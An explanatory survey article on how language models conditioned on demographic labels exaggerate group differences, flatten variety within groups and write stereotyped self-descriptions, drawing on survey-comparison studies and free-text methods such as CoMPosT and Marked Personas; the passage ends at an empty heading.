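# When language models given a demographic label produce caricatures of the group

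## Group labels, real group differences and what counts as caricature

Researchers, pollsters and companies use large language models to imitate members of social groups. They write "a Black woman" or "a 60-year-old Republican" into the model's instructions and treat the output as the sort of answer such a person would give. Group conditioning means giving a model a demographic label or profile so that it answers as, or for, a member of a group. The instruction that does this is called a persona prompt. Some of the resulting answers resemble those of real members of the group, while others are more like caricatures, which reflect the label and nothing else about the person.

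In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked GPT-4 for its thoughts on immigration, speaking from the perspective of a person with impaired vision living in America. The prompt suggested legal status, border patrol and family-based migration as topics. The model wrote of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border" and of perspectives "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me". Blind and partially sighted Americans have views on border patrol and legal status as other people do, but this passage is about having impaired vision.

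### How a model receives a group label, and who supplies it

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the prompts of 47 papers and found that they convey the group in quite different ways. The prompts differ first in how the model takes on the role. A direct prompt reads "You are a Hispanic woman", and a third-person prompt reads "Think of a Hispanic woman". An interview prompt gives a short exchange in which the interviewee has already stated her gender and race, and the model continues as the interviewee. The prompts also differ in how they signal the group. Some use ordinary words, some use the style of a survey file ("a person of gender 'female'"), and some use a name such as "Ms. Hernandez", which leaves the model to infer the rest. Wang and colleagues also tried names, replacing "Black man" with "Darnell Pierre", because they reasoned that online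 text includes its author's name far more often than its author's race.

Survey simulations usually give the model a full profile of each person it imitates. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026), for example, used age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. A model that answers a survey in a person's place is called a synthetic respondent. Labels can also come from users. If a user mentions that she is a retired Black schoolteacher, a system that adapts to its users may tailor its answers to that group.

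Wang and colleagues identified four reasons for putting an identity into a prompt, based on 15 papers. First, some questions only make sense for a member of the group ("What is it like to be a woman in American society today?"). Second, group membership can be relevant to an answer without determining it, as with political opinion. Third, some tasks call for subjective labels, such as whether a message is offensive, and raters from different backgrounds may disagree. Fourth, some users only want a wider range of reactions, for instance to a product idea.

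Commercial users have taken up several of these. Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs tested AI-generated shoppers against 57 consumer surveys on personal-care products, a study that Popular AI (2026) describes in *Can AI predict what customers will buy?*. Political campaigns are being offered focus groups of simulated voters with chosen ages, ethnicities and religions, the subject of Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*. The news outlet Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses on the strength of a simulation by the start-up Aaru, and, as *AI polls are fake polls* points out, did not mention that the "people" were language models. Gallup draws a tighter line. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, see a use for simulated answers in testing questionnaires and forming hypotheses, and rule them out for Gallup's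 published estimates. (Gallup's simulations are digital twins, which start from a real person's own interview and so know much more than a label.)

Standards for success also vary. Aaru's co-founder told Fortune (2026) about an Ernst & Young wealth survey in which 82% of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. About 40% of Aaru's simulated respondents said the same, which the co-founder counted as a success because actual retention is 20% to 30%. This standard measures how well a simulation predicts behaviour. When the aim is to simulate a group's answers, the relevant standard is fidelity, which means matching the average and spread of real members' answers and how those answers relate to their other traits. By that standard, the simulation did poorly, because its average was about 42 percentage points below the survey's.

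### The case for the method: *Out of One, Many*

The idea that a model could have this kind of fidelity comes mainly from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. They argued that because language models reproduce the biases of training text written by many kinds of people, a model holds many different patterns of opinion, and a suitable description at the start of the prompt can bring out a particular group's pattern. They used "algorithmic fidelity" to mean how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background within a model match those within human subpopulations. Their four tests for it were that readers should be unable to tell the model's texts from human ones; that readers should be able to infer the supposed writer's background from the texts; that the answers should follow naturally from the profile; and that the associations among attitudes,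 demographics and behaviour should match those in human data.

Their model was OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. For each participant in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, they wrote a short first-person profile covering race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing and whether the person discussed politics with family and friends. For the first two elections, the profile also gave the person's state and feelings about the American flag. Each profile ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded the probability that GPT-3 gave to each candidate's name. Internet text overrepresents some kinds of people, so they also used the representative survey to replace the model's own mix of people with the real one. They named this procedure silicon sampling.

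GPT-3's simulated votes closely matched the votes respondents reported. Its average probability of a Republican vote was 0.391 in 2012, compared with 0.404 among respondents. The figures were 0.432 and 0.477 in 2016, and 0.472 and 0.412 in 2020, an election held after the training text ended. The tetrachoric correlations (a measure for pairs of yes-or-no variables) between each person's simulated and reported votes were 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 in the three years. Agreement was about as close in most subgroups. The exception was people who leaned to neither party, whose votes are hard to predict by any method.

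In a second test, which went beyond voting, the researchers gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven survey questions and had it predict the twelfth. They then compared how strongly each pair of items was associated in the human and simulated data. The mean difference was 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a third test, GPT-3 and human respondents each listed four words to describe Republicans and Democrats, and 2,873 people rated the lists without knowing their source. The raters judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human-written. They correctly guessed the list-writer's party for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with a third expected by chance. The lower figure for GPT-3 counts against caricature, because an exaggerated partisan ought to be easier to recognise than a real one.

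These early results supported the method and showed that a demographic profile can carry true information into a model's answers. But the voting result is a less demanding test than its correlations suggest. The profiles included party and ideology, which together predict most Americans' presidential vote, so the true group differences were enormous and left little room for exaggeration. The researchers also rounded each probability to a vote before computing the correlations, so profiles at 0.55 and 0.99 both became Republican voters. The correlations therefore cannot show whether the model left the right amount of disagreement among people who share a profile. Argyle and colleagues claimed agreement for groups, not for individuals. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) applied their concept of algorithmic fidelity to the much newer GPT 5.4 and found that the simulated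 samples diverged meaningfully from the human ones.

### Variation between groups and within them

To say that a simulation exaggerates a group difference, one needs a measure of how much the group matters in the first place. Answers to a survey question vary for two reasons. Groups have different averages, which is between-group variation, and people inside each group disagree with one another, which is within-group variation. The two add up to the total. The share of variation explained, or eta-squared (η²), is the between-group part divided by that total:

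η² = between-group variation / (between-group variation + within-group variation)

It runs from 0, where knowing a person's group tells nothing about the answer, to 1, where the group decides it.

Group labels tend to explain only a small share of the variation in people's responses. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that in the General Social Survey, a large survey of American attitudes, people's political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and only about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier regression analysis in which the traits used in persona prompts explained less than 10% of the variance in most subjective tasks.

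For example, suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size support a policy. For a yes-or-no question, the variance is the share saying yes times the share saying no. Overall support is 50%, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Within each group, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The remaining 0.01 is the variance between the groups, so η² is 0.01 / 0.25, or 4%.

Suppose a model simulates the same two groups and returns 90% and 10% support. Overall support is still 50%, so someone who checked only that figure would find no error. But the between-group variance has risen to 0.16, the within-group variance has fallen to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and group membership now explains 64% of the variation. In the real population, two people picked at random disagree 48% of the time if they are from the same group and 52% of the time if they are from different groups. In the simulated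 population, the figures are 18% and 82%.

The wider gap between the groups and the lost variety within them are equivalent here, because the overall average on a yes-or-no question determines the total variance. If the model gets that average right, adding variance between the groups means removing the same amount within them.

The two errors need not occur together if the average can change. If the model puts both groups at 95%, the gap and η² fall to zero, but nearly all the variety within each group disappears too, and two members of the same group disagree less than 10% of the time. Putting both groups at 50% also removes the gap, but leaves each group as divided as it can be.

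| | Support in the two groups | Overall support | Gap (points) | Within-group variance | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real population | 60% and 40% | 50% | 20 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Simulation pushes groups apart | 90% and 10% | 50% | 80 | 0.09 | 64% |
| Simulation makes everyone agree | 95% and 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Simulation ignores the group | 50% and 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |

*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center study (Smith, 2026), found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups and also to portray some answers as nearly universal. The same set of respondents can show both errors on different questions.

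The link is even looser for questions with a longer answer scale. Suppose two groups average 4.2 and 3.8 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group. Group then explains about 2% of the variation. If a model moved the averages to 5 and 3 but kept the spread, η² would rise to 31%. If it instead kept the averages and shrank the spread to 0.5, η² would still rise to 14%. So a high η² alone does not prove that the model's gap is wrong, and a careful comparison gives the gap and the spread separately. Bang and colleagues reported both, and found party gaps that were too wide and within-party spreads that were too narrow in the same simulations.

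### "Flattening" and caricature

The between-group gap is the difference between two groups' average answers. Gap exaggeration means the simulated gap is larger than the real one, and gap shrinkage means it is smaller. Within-group flattening means simulated members of one group resemble each other more than real members do.

The unqualified term "flattening" is best avoided because the literature uses it in two senses. Wang and colleagues use it to mean the loss of variety within a group, as when answers written in a non-binary person's name keep returning to the same difficulty with pronouns. Chen and colleagues use it to mean the loss of differences between groups, and report that models exaggerate those differences for identity-linked attitudes. The two findings are compatible, since the simulation at 90% and 10% both reduces variety within groups and exaggerates the difference between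 them.

In *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), a simulation is a caricature to the degree that it exaggerates the traits that distinguish the persona, beyond a meaningful response to the topic. The definition is adapted from writing on drawn caricatures, which exaggerate the features that set the sitter apart from other people rather than distorting the face at random. In the paper's example, GPT-4 responded on the topic of computers and electronics. As "a person" it wrote about the topic, but as "a nonbinary person" it wrote about identity and activism. *CoMPosT* allows that a persona may properly change an answer, because opinion on some topics does differ greatly between groups.

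Cheng and colleagues measure exaggeration by comparing each answer with what the same model writes when the prompt leaves out the persona or the topic. This suits free text, for which survey figures rarely exist, but it doesn't compare the model's answers with those of real group members. Where human answers are available, they are a better baseline, and a caricature can then be defined as a portrayal in which group membership determines answers more than it does among real people.

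How much a model's answers should differ between groups depends on the task. Lutz and colleagues hold that survey answers should differ as much as the groups' real opinions do, but that self-descriptions should not differ by race or gender alone, since there is little evidence that real people's do. A simulated result of 90% agreement in one group and 10% in another is accurate if the groups really are that divided on the question, but a caricature if the real figures are 60% and 40%. A single answer is not enough to identify a caricature. Some partially sighted American may think about the border mainly in terms of pictures of it, and the fault in GPT-4's answer would be giving that person's reply for all partially sighted Americans.

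## Comparisons of simulated answers with real surveys

Researchers can judge whether a model's answers are typical of a group by comparing them with opinion surveys, which record real answers from many of its members. They usually start with the data file of a completed survey, where each row holds one person's traits and answers. For each row, they write the traits but not the answers into a persona prompt, then ask the model the same question with the same response options. This produces a simulated survey with the same mix of people as the real one. Some researchers ask the model for one answer per profile, while others ask for the probability of each possible answer.

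A simulated survey can match a real one in some respects and not in others. Overall averages are usually the easiest to match. Researchers can also compare the gaps between groups, the spread of answers within each group, and how opinions correlate with respondents' traits and with one another.

*Missing the Margins* (2025) reviewed 211 papers on how language models represent demographic groups. Of these papers, 29% concluded that models are representative. Most of the others found no evidence of this, or found it only for certain groups.

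### Plausible averages, too little variety

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. They built personas from the demographic and political traits of respondents to a US election survey, and asked how each persona felt about a list of social and political groups. Election surveys measure this with a "feeling thermometer", a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

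The simulated ratings had plausible averages but varied less than the human ones. The researchers also used regressions to estimate how much each trait shifts a rating when the other traits stay the same. The estimates from the simulated data often differed from those in the survey, and some had the opposite sign, which is a more serious error than a gap of the wrong size. Suppose older people rate a group more warmly than younger people with otherwise identical profiles, but the simulated older people rate it more coldly. Anyone who studied only the simulation would draw the opposite conclusion about age.

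Bisbee and colleagues also found that small changes in a prompt's wording changed the distribution of answers, and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, so the exact size of its errors matters little now, but tests of much newer models have found the same lack of variety.

### How much group membership explains

Chen and colleagues used the same procedure on two surveys to test four models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They took ten questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as happiness, the death penalty, abortion, gender roles and confidence in banks. They took another 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries, on subjects such as corruption, immigration, science and religion. The American profiles listed age, sex, race,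 education, region, political views and party. The international profiles listed country, age group, sex, education and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside.

The study's main baseline for the models was a lookup table built from half of the human data. For an American respondent, the table finds people with the same education, race, sex and political views and predicts their most common answer. If it has fewer than 20 such people, it uses a broader group. This is about the simplest use of demographic information, and any model that represents a group better than a table of past answers does should predict more accurately.

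No model predicted individual answers better than the table did. On the American questions, the table and the best model were both right 58.9% of the time, while a logistic regression (a standard statistical model) using the same traits reached 62.2%. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time and the models between 17% and 28%. The models did much better on the overall distribution of answers. When Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities instead of single answers, the simulated American totals were almost the same as the real ones, so a check of those totals alone would have missed the errors in individual answers.

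The study then compared η², the share of variation that group membership explains, in the human and simulated answers. The largest differences were for political views, which explained 60% to 69% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles in the simulated answers, but 10% in the human answers. For confidence in banks, political views explained up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers and 1.5% in the human answers. Across the survey's seven categories from liberal to conservative, the proportion of real people with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24%.

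The typical increase in η² was much smaller, with a median between 0.03 and 0.14 in 15 of the 16 combinations of model, survey and prompt format. The remaining median, 0.38, rests on a single comparison, because the smallest model's output was unusable 85% of the time. The measure requires ordered answers, and only three of the ten American questions (happiness, gender roles and confidence in banks) have them. The two headline results therefore come from a very short list of questions, and both group people by political views, while the medians also include groupings such as sex and education. The headline results show how much a model can exaggerate group differences when a political label is paired with a question that sounds political, but they are a poor guide to the effect of labels such as "woman" or "college graduate".

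Chen and colleagues also used Cramér's V, a measure of association that doesn't need ordered answers, so they could include all ten American questions. On that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the four models, showed a statistically clear exaggeration in 22 of 40 American comparisons (55%). On η², it did so in 10 of 12 comparisons (83%).

Some of the median increase may also be an accident of sample size. Even when groups do not differ at all, their averages in a small sample will differ a little by chance, and η² counts those differences as real. With *k* groups and *n* people, the value to expect from chance alone is

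(*k* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

With seven political categories and 100 people, the η² expected by chance alone is 6/99, or about 6%. With two sexes it is about 1%. Chen and colleagues computed the human η² from the full surveys of thousands of people, where this bias is close to zero, but the models answered for only about 100 people per question. The paper describes checks for multiple comparisons, repeated respondents, survey weights and sample size, but no correction for this bias, and resampling the same respondents does not remove it. An increase of 0.05 in a typical comparison could therefore be partly or wholly due to chance. The bias grows with the number of groups, so it is most serious where the study groups about 90 people per question by country. An increase from 1.5% to 67% for seven political categories is far too large for this bias to explain.

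The paper also applies these results to a marketing decision, in which a company wants to know which segment of the public is keenest on something and by how much. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median simulated gap between the highest and lowest segments was 2.3 times the real gap on the American questions and 2.5 times on the international ones. Across the four models, the medians ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 times. Sonnet picked the wrong top segment in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. In 28% of the international comparisons, it produced a gap of at least 25 points where the real gap was 10 points or less, and for two of the other models this figure reached 41%.

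Chance inflates these gaps too. If seven groups of 14 people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, the highest and lowest groups would differ by about 35 points on average. Picking the wrong top segment also matters little when the real segments are nearly level. But some of the errors are too large for either point to explain. On whether government or individuals should take responsibility for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while simulated ones differed by 74 (confidence interval 60 to 86).

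Using a more capable model did not help. Sonnet's median increase in η² was larger than that of the smaller model, Haiku, on both surveys and with both prompt formats. One possible reason is that the single-answer prompt told the model to predict a person's answer "based only on this profile", and a model that predicts well would then give the same likely answer for everyone with the same profile.

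Chen and colleagues gave their models only a short list of traits. Smith, reporting for the Pew Research Center, found exaggerated gaps and near-universal answers in digital twins built from profiles of real people, so using such profiles evidently does not always prevent caricature.

### Opinions that hang together too tightly

A simulation can get the averages and the gaps between groups right on every question and still misrepresent people, because it can combine their answers wrongly. Suppose 60% of a group supports one policy and 60% supports another. If the two opinions are unrelated, 36% of the group supports both. If the same people support both, the figure is 60%. Each policy's total is the same in both cases, but in the second, everyone either supports both policies or opposes both.

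Political scientists use "constraint" to mean how well a person's opinions on one subject predict their opinions on others. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, measured it in 28 language models and in the 2024 General Social Survey, using 52 questions about attitudes. They estimated how strongly each pair of answers was correlated, then summarised the results in two ways.

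One summary was the share of all variation that lies along the first principal component, the weighted combination of answers that captures more of the differences between people than any other. If every pair of the 52 answers had the same correlation, *r*, this share would be (1 + 51*r*) / 52. A correlation of 0.1 gives 12%, and a correlation of 0.4 gives 41%, so fairly modest correlations can produce a population in which one number about a person predicts a great deal about their answers.

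The other summary used the determinant of the table of correlations. The determinant is 1 if all the answers are uncorrelated and falls to 0 if at least one answer follows exactly from the others. Unlike the first component, it reflects all linear dependence among the answers, including dependence outside the main dimension.

Constraint, the degree to which opinions correlate with one another, was substantially higher in the models than in the human survey. When Barrie and Cerina removed the part of each correlation that the persona's traits could account for, constraint fell far more in the models than in people. Much of the correlation among simulated people's opinions therefore comes from their demographic profiles, whereas real people's opinions are correlated mostly for reasons that a list of traits doesn't capture.

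The models also gave too much weight to the leading dimension of American opinion and lacked some of the secondary ones. Secondary dimensions would probably capture, for instance, people who are left-wing on economic policy but traditional about the family. Without these dimensions, a simulation has too few such people, even if it reproduces the main division well.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reached a similar result in Europe with a different measure. It compared how 14,000 European Social Survey participants answered 15 attitude questions with the answers of one synthetic respondent for each participant, built from that person's recorded traits. Across 28 countries, the human answers varied along nearly ten effective dimensions and the simulated ones along about five. Bang and colleagues cite Shi and Haupt, who found that the opinions of simulated philosophers were too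 strongly correlated across questions, and Williams and colleagues, who found that neither persona prompts nor further training reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey.

*Answering the persona, not the person* also tested whether running the same persona many times recovers the missing variety. The variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people who share a profile, so a hundred runs of one profile are closer to one person answering a hundred times than to a hundred people.

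### Gaps that grow on some topics and shrink on others

The evidence so far suggests that models exaggerate group differences, but the broadest comparison found that they exaggerate differences on some topics and understate them on others. That study, *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys of the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values, and the groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models rarely identified which groups differed most, and different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

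On some questions about access to services and other lived experience, the models erased differences that the surveys had found. On other questions they exaggerated differences by education, sex, and race or ethnicity. For someone planning a health service, an erased difference in access may do more harm than an exaggerated difference in opinion, because it hides the people the service is failing to reach.

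Ratto also compared the models with an even simpler baseline than Chen and colleagues' lookup table, which was to give every group the survey's overall average. The models' group-specific answers were less accurate than that average, which should be easy to beat because it ignores group differences. Suppose real support is 60% in one group and 40% in another of equal size. The overall average, 50%, is then wrong by 10 points for each. A model that put the groups at 55% and 45% would be wrong by only 5 points, and one that put them at 70% and 30% would do no worse than the average. A model that does worse than the average must therefore have reversed the gap between the groups, made it more than twice its real size, or got the overall figure wrong.

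*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) likewise tested demographic profiles, using two open-weight models and more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs from the American data in the World Values Survey. Adding a profile of several traits brought no clear overall improvement and often made the match with real answers significantly worse. The profiles changed very little on most questions. The worse matches were concentrated in a small number of questions and in underrepresented subgroups, so an average over all questions would have made the profiles look almost harmless.

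These studies used different models, topics and ways of obtaining an answer, and any of these differences could explain why they disagree on whether gaps grow or shrink. They agree that a model's overall average is a poor guide to its accuracy about groups.

### The groups with the largest errors

Ratto found that the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the groups with especially large errors in Pew's tests included Republicans and Black adults. A general lean to the left in a model's answers might explain the errors about Republicans, but it less obviously explains those about Black adults, most of whom vote for Democrats.

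Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of real people, has published a series of tests of synthetic respondents. It has a commercial reason to find fault with them, though academic studies have also found that models are weak on subgroups. Its first report, from 2025, found a similar pattern on questions that should be easy for models. The company turned 1,500 of its survey respondents into personas and asked several models about approval of Donald Trump and voting for Congress. The overall figures were off by 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and the error on disapproval of Trump among Black respondents was 15 points. About 3% of the real respondents answered "don't know", but the models almost never did.

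Later reports in the series reached similar conclusions. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* put the average subgroup error in the first study at more than 10 points, even for Trump's approval rating, compared with about 4 points for the public as a whole. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* found models "severely lacking" on novel questions of public opinion. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, found that simulated samples also failed to reproduce human patterns on nonpolitical questions. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large US election study and also found weaknesses in subgroup analysis, which supporters of synthetic respondents often present as one of the method's strengths.

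Simulated respondents are most attractive for groups that are expensive to survey because they are small or hard to reach. But these may also be the groups that models get most wrong.

### Limits of the survey comparison

The human benchmark is also weakest for small groups. A survey only estimates a group's opinion, and the typical error of that estimate (its standard error) depends on how many members took part. For a question that divides a group evenly, the standard error is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of people, so for 100 people it is 5 points. A gap between two groups combines the errors of both, so for two groups of 100 its standard error is about 7 points and the usual 95% margin is about 14 points either way. In a survey of 1,500 people, a group that makes up 5% of the population has about 75 members, and an apparent model error of 6 points for that group could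 easily be due to sampling error in the survey.

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) recommends that researchers count the error in both groups before interpreting a difference between them. It also warns that good overall accuracy can conceal poor predictions for a small group. To account for noise in the survey, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split the human respondents at random into two halves, 1,000 times, and checked how well one half predicted the other. The agreement between the halves sets a reasonable limit on how closely a model can be expected to match the survey. *Necessary for What?* (2026) examines only the group differences that the survey itself supports, though this leaves out many comparisons that involve small groups.

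Models may also have seen the survey results in training. The General Social Survey and the World Values Survey are public, and news reports and academic papers repeat their results, so a model may recall a published figure. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites Doudkin's argument that matching published totals does not show whether a model has simulated respondents or directly estimated the population's answer. Chen and colleagues reply that memory would help a model with the overall totals but would not fix its other failures. That seems right for exaggerated gaps, since a model that recalled the real gap in confidence in banks should reproduce it accurately. But the possibility of recall makes accurate totals weaker evidence of understanding.

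*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* registered its predictions before residents had answered the survey, so the model could not have memorized the answers. The simulated respondents still agreed with one another more than people did, so the shortage of variety is not limited to familiar questions. They did better on group differences. On three of the four group divisions tested, they anticipated which questions would separate the groups and in which direction. The exception was ideology, where one might expect a model to have the most information. In a pilot on an earlier wave of the survey, the simulation got the direction of the ideological difference right on only 12 of 32 questions, compared with about 16 expected by chance.

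Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tested synthetic survey data against the results of 14 Senate races in November 2026. The synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. Statewide results cannot show whether the simulations were right about the groups within each state.

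A survey comparison can show that a simulated gap between groups is wrong, but not why. Black and white respondents in an American survey also differ in party, region, income and religion, and a profile may list several of these traits at once. If the simulated gap between Black and white respondents is twice the real one, the model may be exaggerating the effect of race, or it may be exaggerating the effect of party, which widens the gap because a larger share of Black respondents are Democrats. The simulated gap could even be the right size because two errors cancel out, such as too much weight on race and too little on income.

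To separate these explanations, researchers have to change one trait in a profile and keep the rest the same. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) did this for each demographic field and found that the models' answers changed with every one, including where human data did not support an effect.

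## Studies of free text written in a group's name

A multiple-choice survey records which option a simulated person picks, but not what that person would say about it. Two personas might both support cheaper buses, one because fares have gone up and the other out of pride in her heritage, and the survey would record the same answer for both. Free-text answers show whether a persona talks about the question or about its own identity.

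In *CoMPosT*, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write forum comments on how to read guitar music. Writing as a man, it praised a guide for its clear steps and examples, while as a nonbinary person it wrote that music "does not adhere to any specific gender norms" and encouraged readers to express their authentic selves. Neither comment takes a position that survey data could show to be wrong.

### Measuring whether a persona stays on the topic

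*CoMPosT* turns this contrast into a score. GPT-4 completed the sentence "A [persona] posted the following comment on [topic] to an online forum" for 15 personas, which covered race, gender, age and political ideology and included a plain "person". Half of the 60 topics came from the how-to site WikiHow and half from the debate site ProCon.org. Each subject had a broad and a narrow version, such as cars and overcoming a fear of driving. The model wrote 100 comments for every combination of persona and topic.

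The method starts with two comparison texts. The default-persona text comes from the same prompt with "a person" in place of the group, and shows how the model treats the topic when the prompt mentions no identity. The default-topic text comes from a prompt that specifies only the persona and leaves out the topic.

The next step, individuation, tests whether a classifier can tell the persona's comments from those of "a person" on the same topic. The researchers converted each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, then trained the classifier on 80% of the comments and tested it on the rest. Guessing would be right half the time, and the lowest average accuracy was 65%. The personas "man" and "woman" were the hardest to distinguish from "a person". When the researchers put survey questions to the personas in an interview format,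 accuracy was above 95% for all of them, though high accuracy alone does not show that the responses are caricatures.

The last step is exaggeration. The researchers found the words that were statistically typical of each comparison text, and used their embeddings to draw a line from "typical of the topic" to "typical of the persona". They measured how far each kind of text leans towards the persona's end and rescaled the result:

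exaggeration = (persona on topic − default persona) / (default topic − default persona)

A score of 0 means the persona's text on the topic reads like that of "a person" on the same topic, and a score of 1 means it reads like the persona's text with no topic given. Suppose the lean is −0.2 for a person writing about cars, 0.3 for a nonbinary person with no topic, and 0.1 for a nonbinary person writing about cars. The exaggeration score is then (0.1 − (−0.2)) / (0.3 − (−0.2)), or 0.6.

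In the forum comments, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores. In the interviews, the top five were the same except that an 80-year-old replaced the Black persona. Men and women scored lowest, and Asian personas also scored fairly low. The topics that produced the most caricature were health, philosophy and religion, education, relationships, and finance, which are all broad and uncontroversial. Narrower topics produced less. Across five versions of the health topic, from the single word to a detailed question about coping with a very dark period, scores fell as the wording became more specific. A likely reason is that a word like "health" gives the model so little to discuss that the label becomes the most informative part of the prompt.

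The score has two limitations. First, it measures text against the model's own idea of "a person", which, as the researchers acknowledge, tends to be Western, white and male. A low score for "man" may partly mean that the model's default person already writes like a man. Second, the score can miss a stereotype that doesn't push the text away from the topic. GPT-4's text for "woman" scored low, yet when the prompt gave no topic, the text praised her new vacuum cleaner.

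### Words that mark a group

Another method is to find the words that distinguish a group's texts from those of a reference group. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They took the idea from linguistics, where speakers mention a "marked" category explicitly and treat an unmarked one as the default. The study used White people and men as its unmarked reference groups; American texts, for example, often mention that someone is Black but seldom that someone is White.

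For each word, the method compares the odds of its appearing in the two sets of texts:

z = (log-odds in the group's texts − log-odds in the reference texts) / standard error

A word counts as marked if *z* is above 1.96. For an intersectional group such as Black women, the word must pass this test against both White personas and male personas. The researchers don't have to decide in advance what the stereotypes are, which matters because many of the marked words sound like praise. GPT-4 described Black women as having "strength and resilience" in their eyes, and Asian women as petite and graceful.

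Not every marked word is a stereotype, however. At a threshold of 1.96, about one word in 40 is marked by chance, so some 50 words in a vocabulary of 2,000 might be marked without any real difference, although the method's smoothing of word counts should reduce this. The lists are more convincing when the same few themes keep appearing in them.

A bigger objection is that the prompt itself invites stereotypes. A person told to speak as a Black woman would probably also mention being a Black woman. For *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal*, Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea (2022) asked Black and White Americans to describe themselves, both as they are and as if they were the other race. The people who imagined being Black wrote the most stereotyped texts, so the instruction does bring out stereotypes in humans. *Marked Personas* gave models the same prompts and counted words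 from an existing list of stereotypes. The models' texts contained more of these words than the human texts did, so the instruction explains only part of the problem. The models used only the flattering or neutral words on the list, such as "tall" and "athletic", while the people used a wider range.

*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 756 self-descriptions from 126 Americans with texts that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 wrote as personas matched to these people. The participants and the models answered the same six questions, on topics such as their average day, values and skills. The prompts gave the models race alone, race and age, race with age and gender, or a full profile that added occupation, nationality and relationship status. The table shows some of the words that most distinguished each group's texts from those of White personas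 or White participants.

| Group | Typical of the models' texts | Typical of people's own texts |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Atlanta, resilience, justice, jazz | analytical, career, tech, friendly |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, elders, wisdom, land | helping, business, festival, native |
| Asian | immigrant, heritage, expectations, kimchi | math, anime, student, games |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots, heritage | science, technical, God, design |

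White personas had their own racially coded words, including "hiking", "Midwest" and "honesty". The personas' text was also more positive than the participants' text. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 and Hispanic participants 0.48. Racially coded words remained prominent even when the prompt gave the persona an occupation and a relationship status to talk about.

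The human column calls for some caution because each group had between 21 and 28 members. One or two enthusiasts could have put "anime" on the list, and "math" would have looked like a stereotype if a model had written it for Asian personas. The instructions also differed. The models were prompted with "You are a 32-year-old Black woman", while the people were asked about themselves in a survey presented as a study of how individuals express their identities. This comparison suits a company that wants to use personas in place of real self-descriptions. It can't show that a model stereotypes more than a person would under the same instruction, which was the purpose of the comparison in *Marked Personas*.

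### Insiders, outsiders and the model's version

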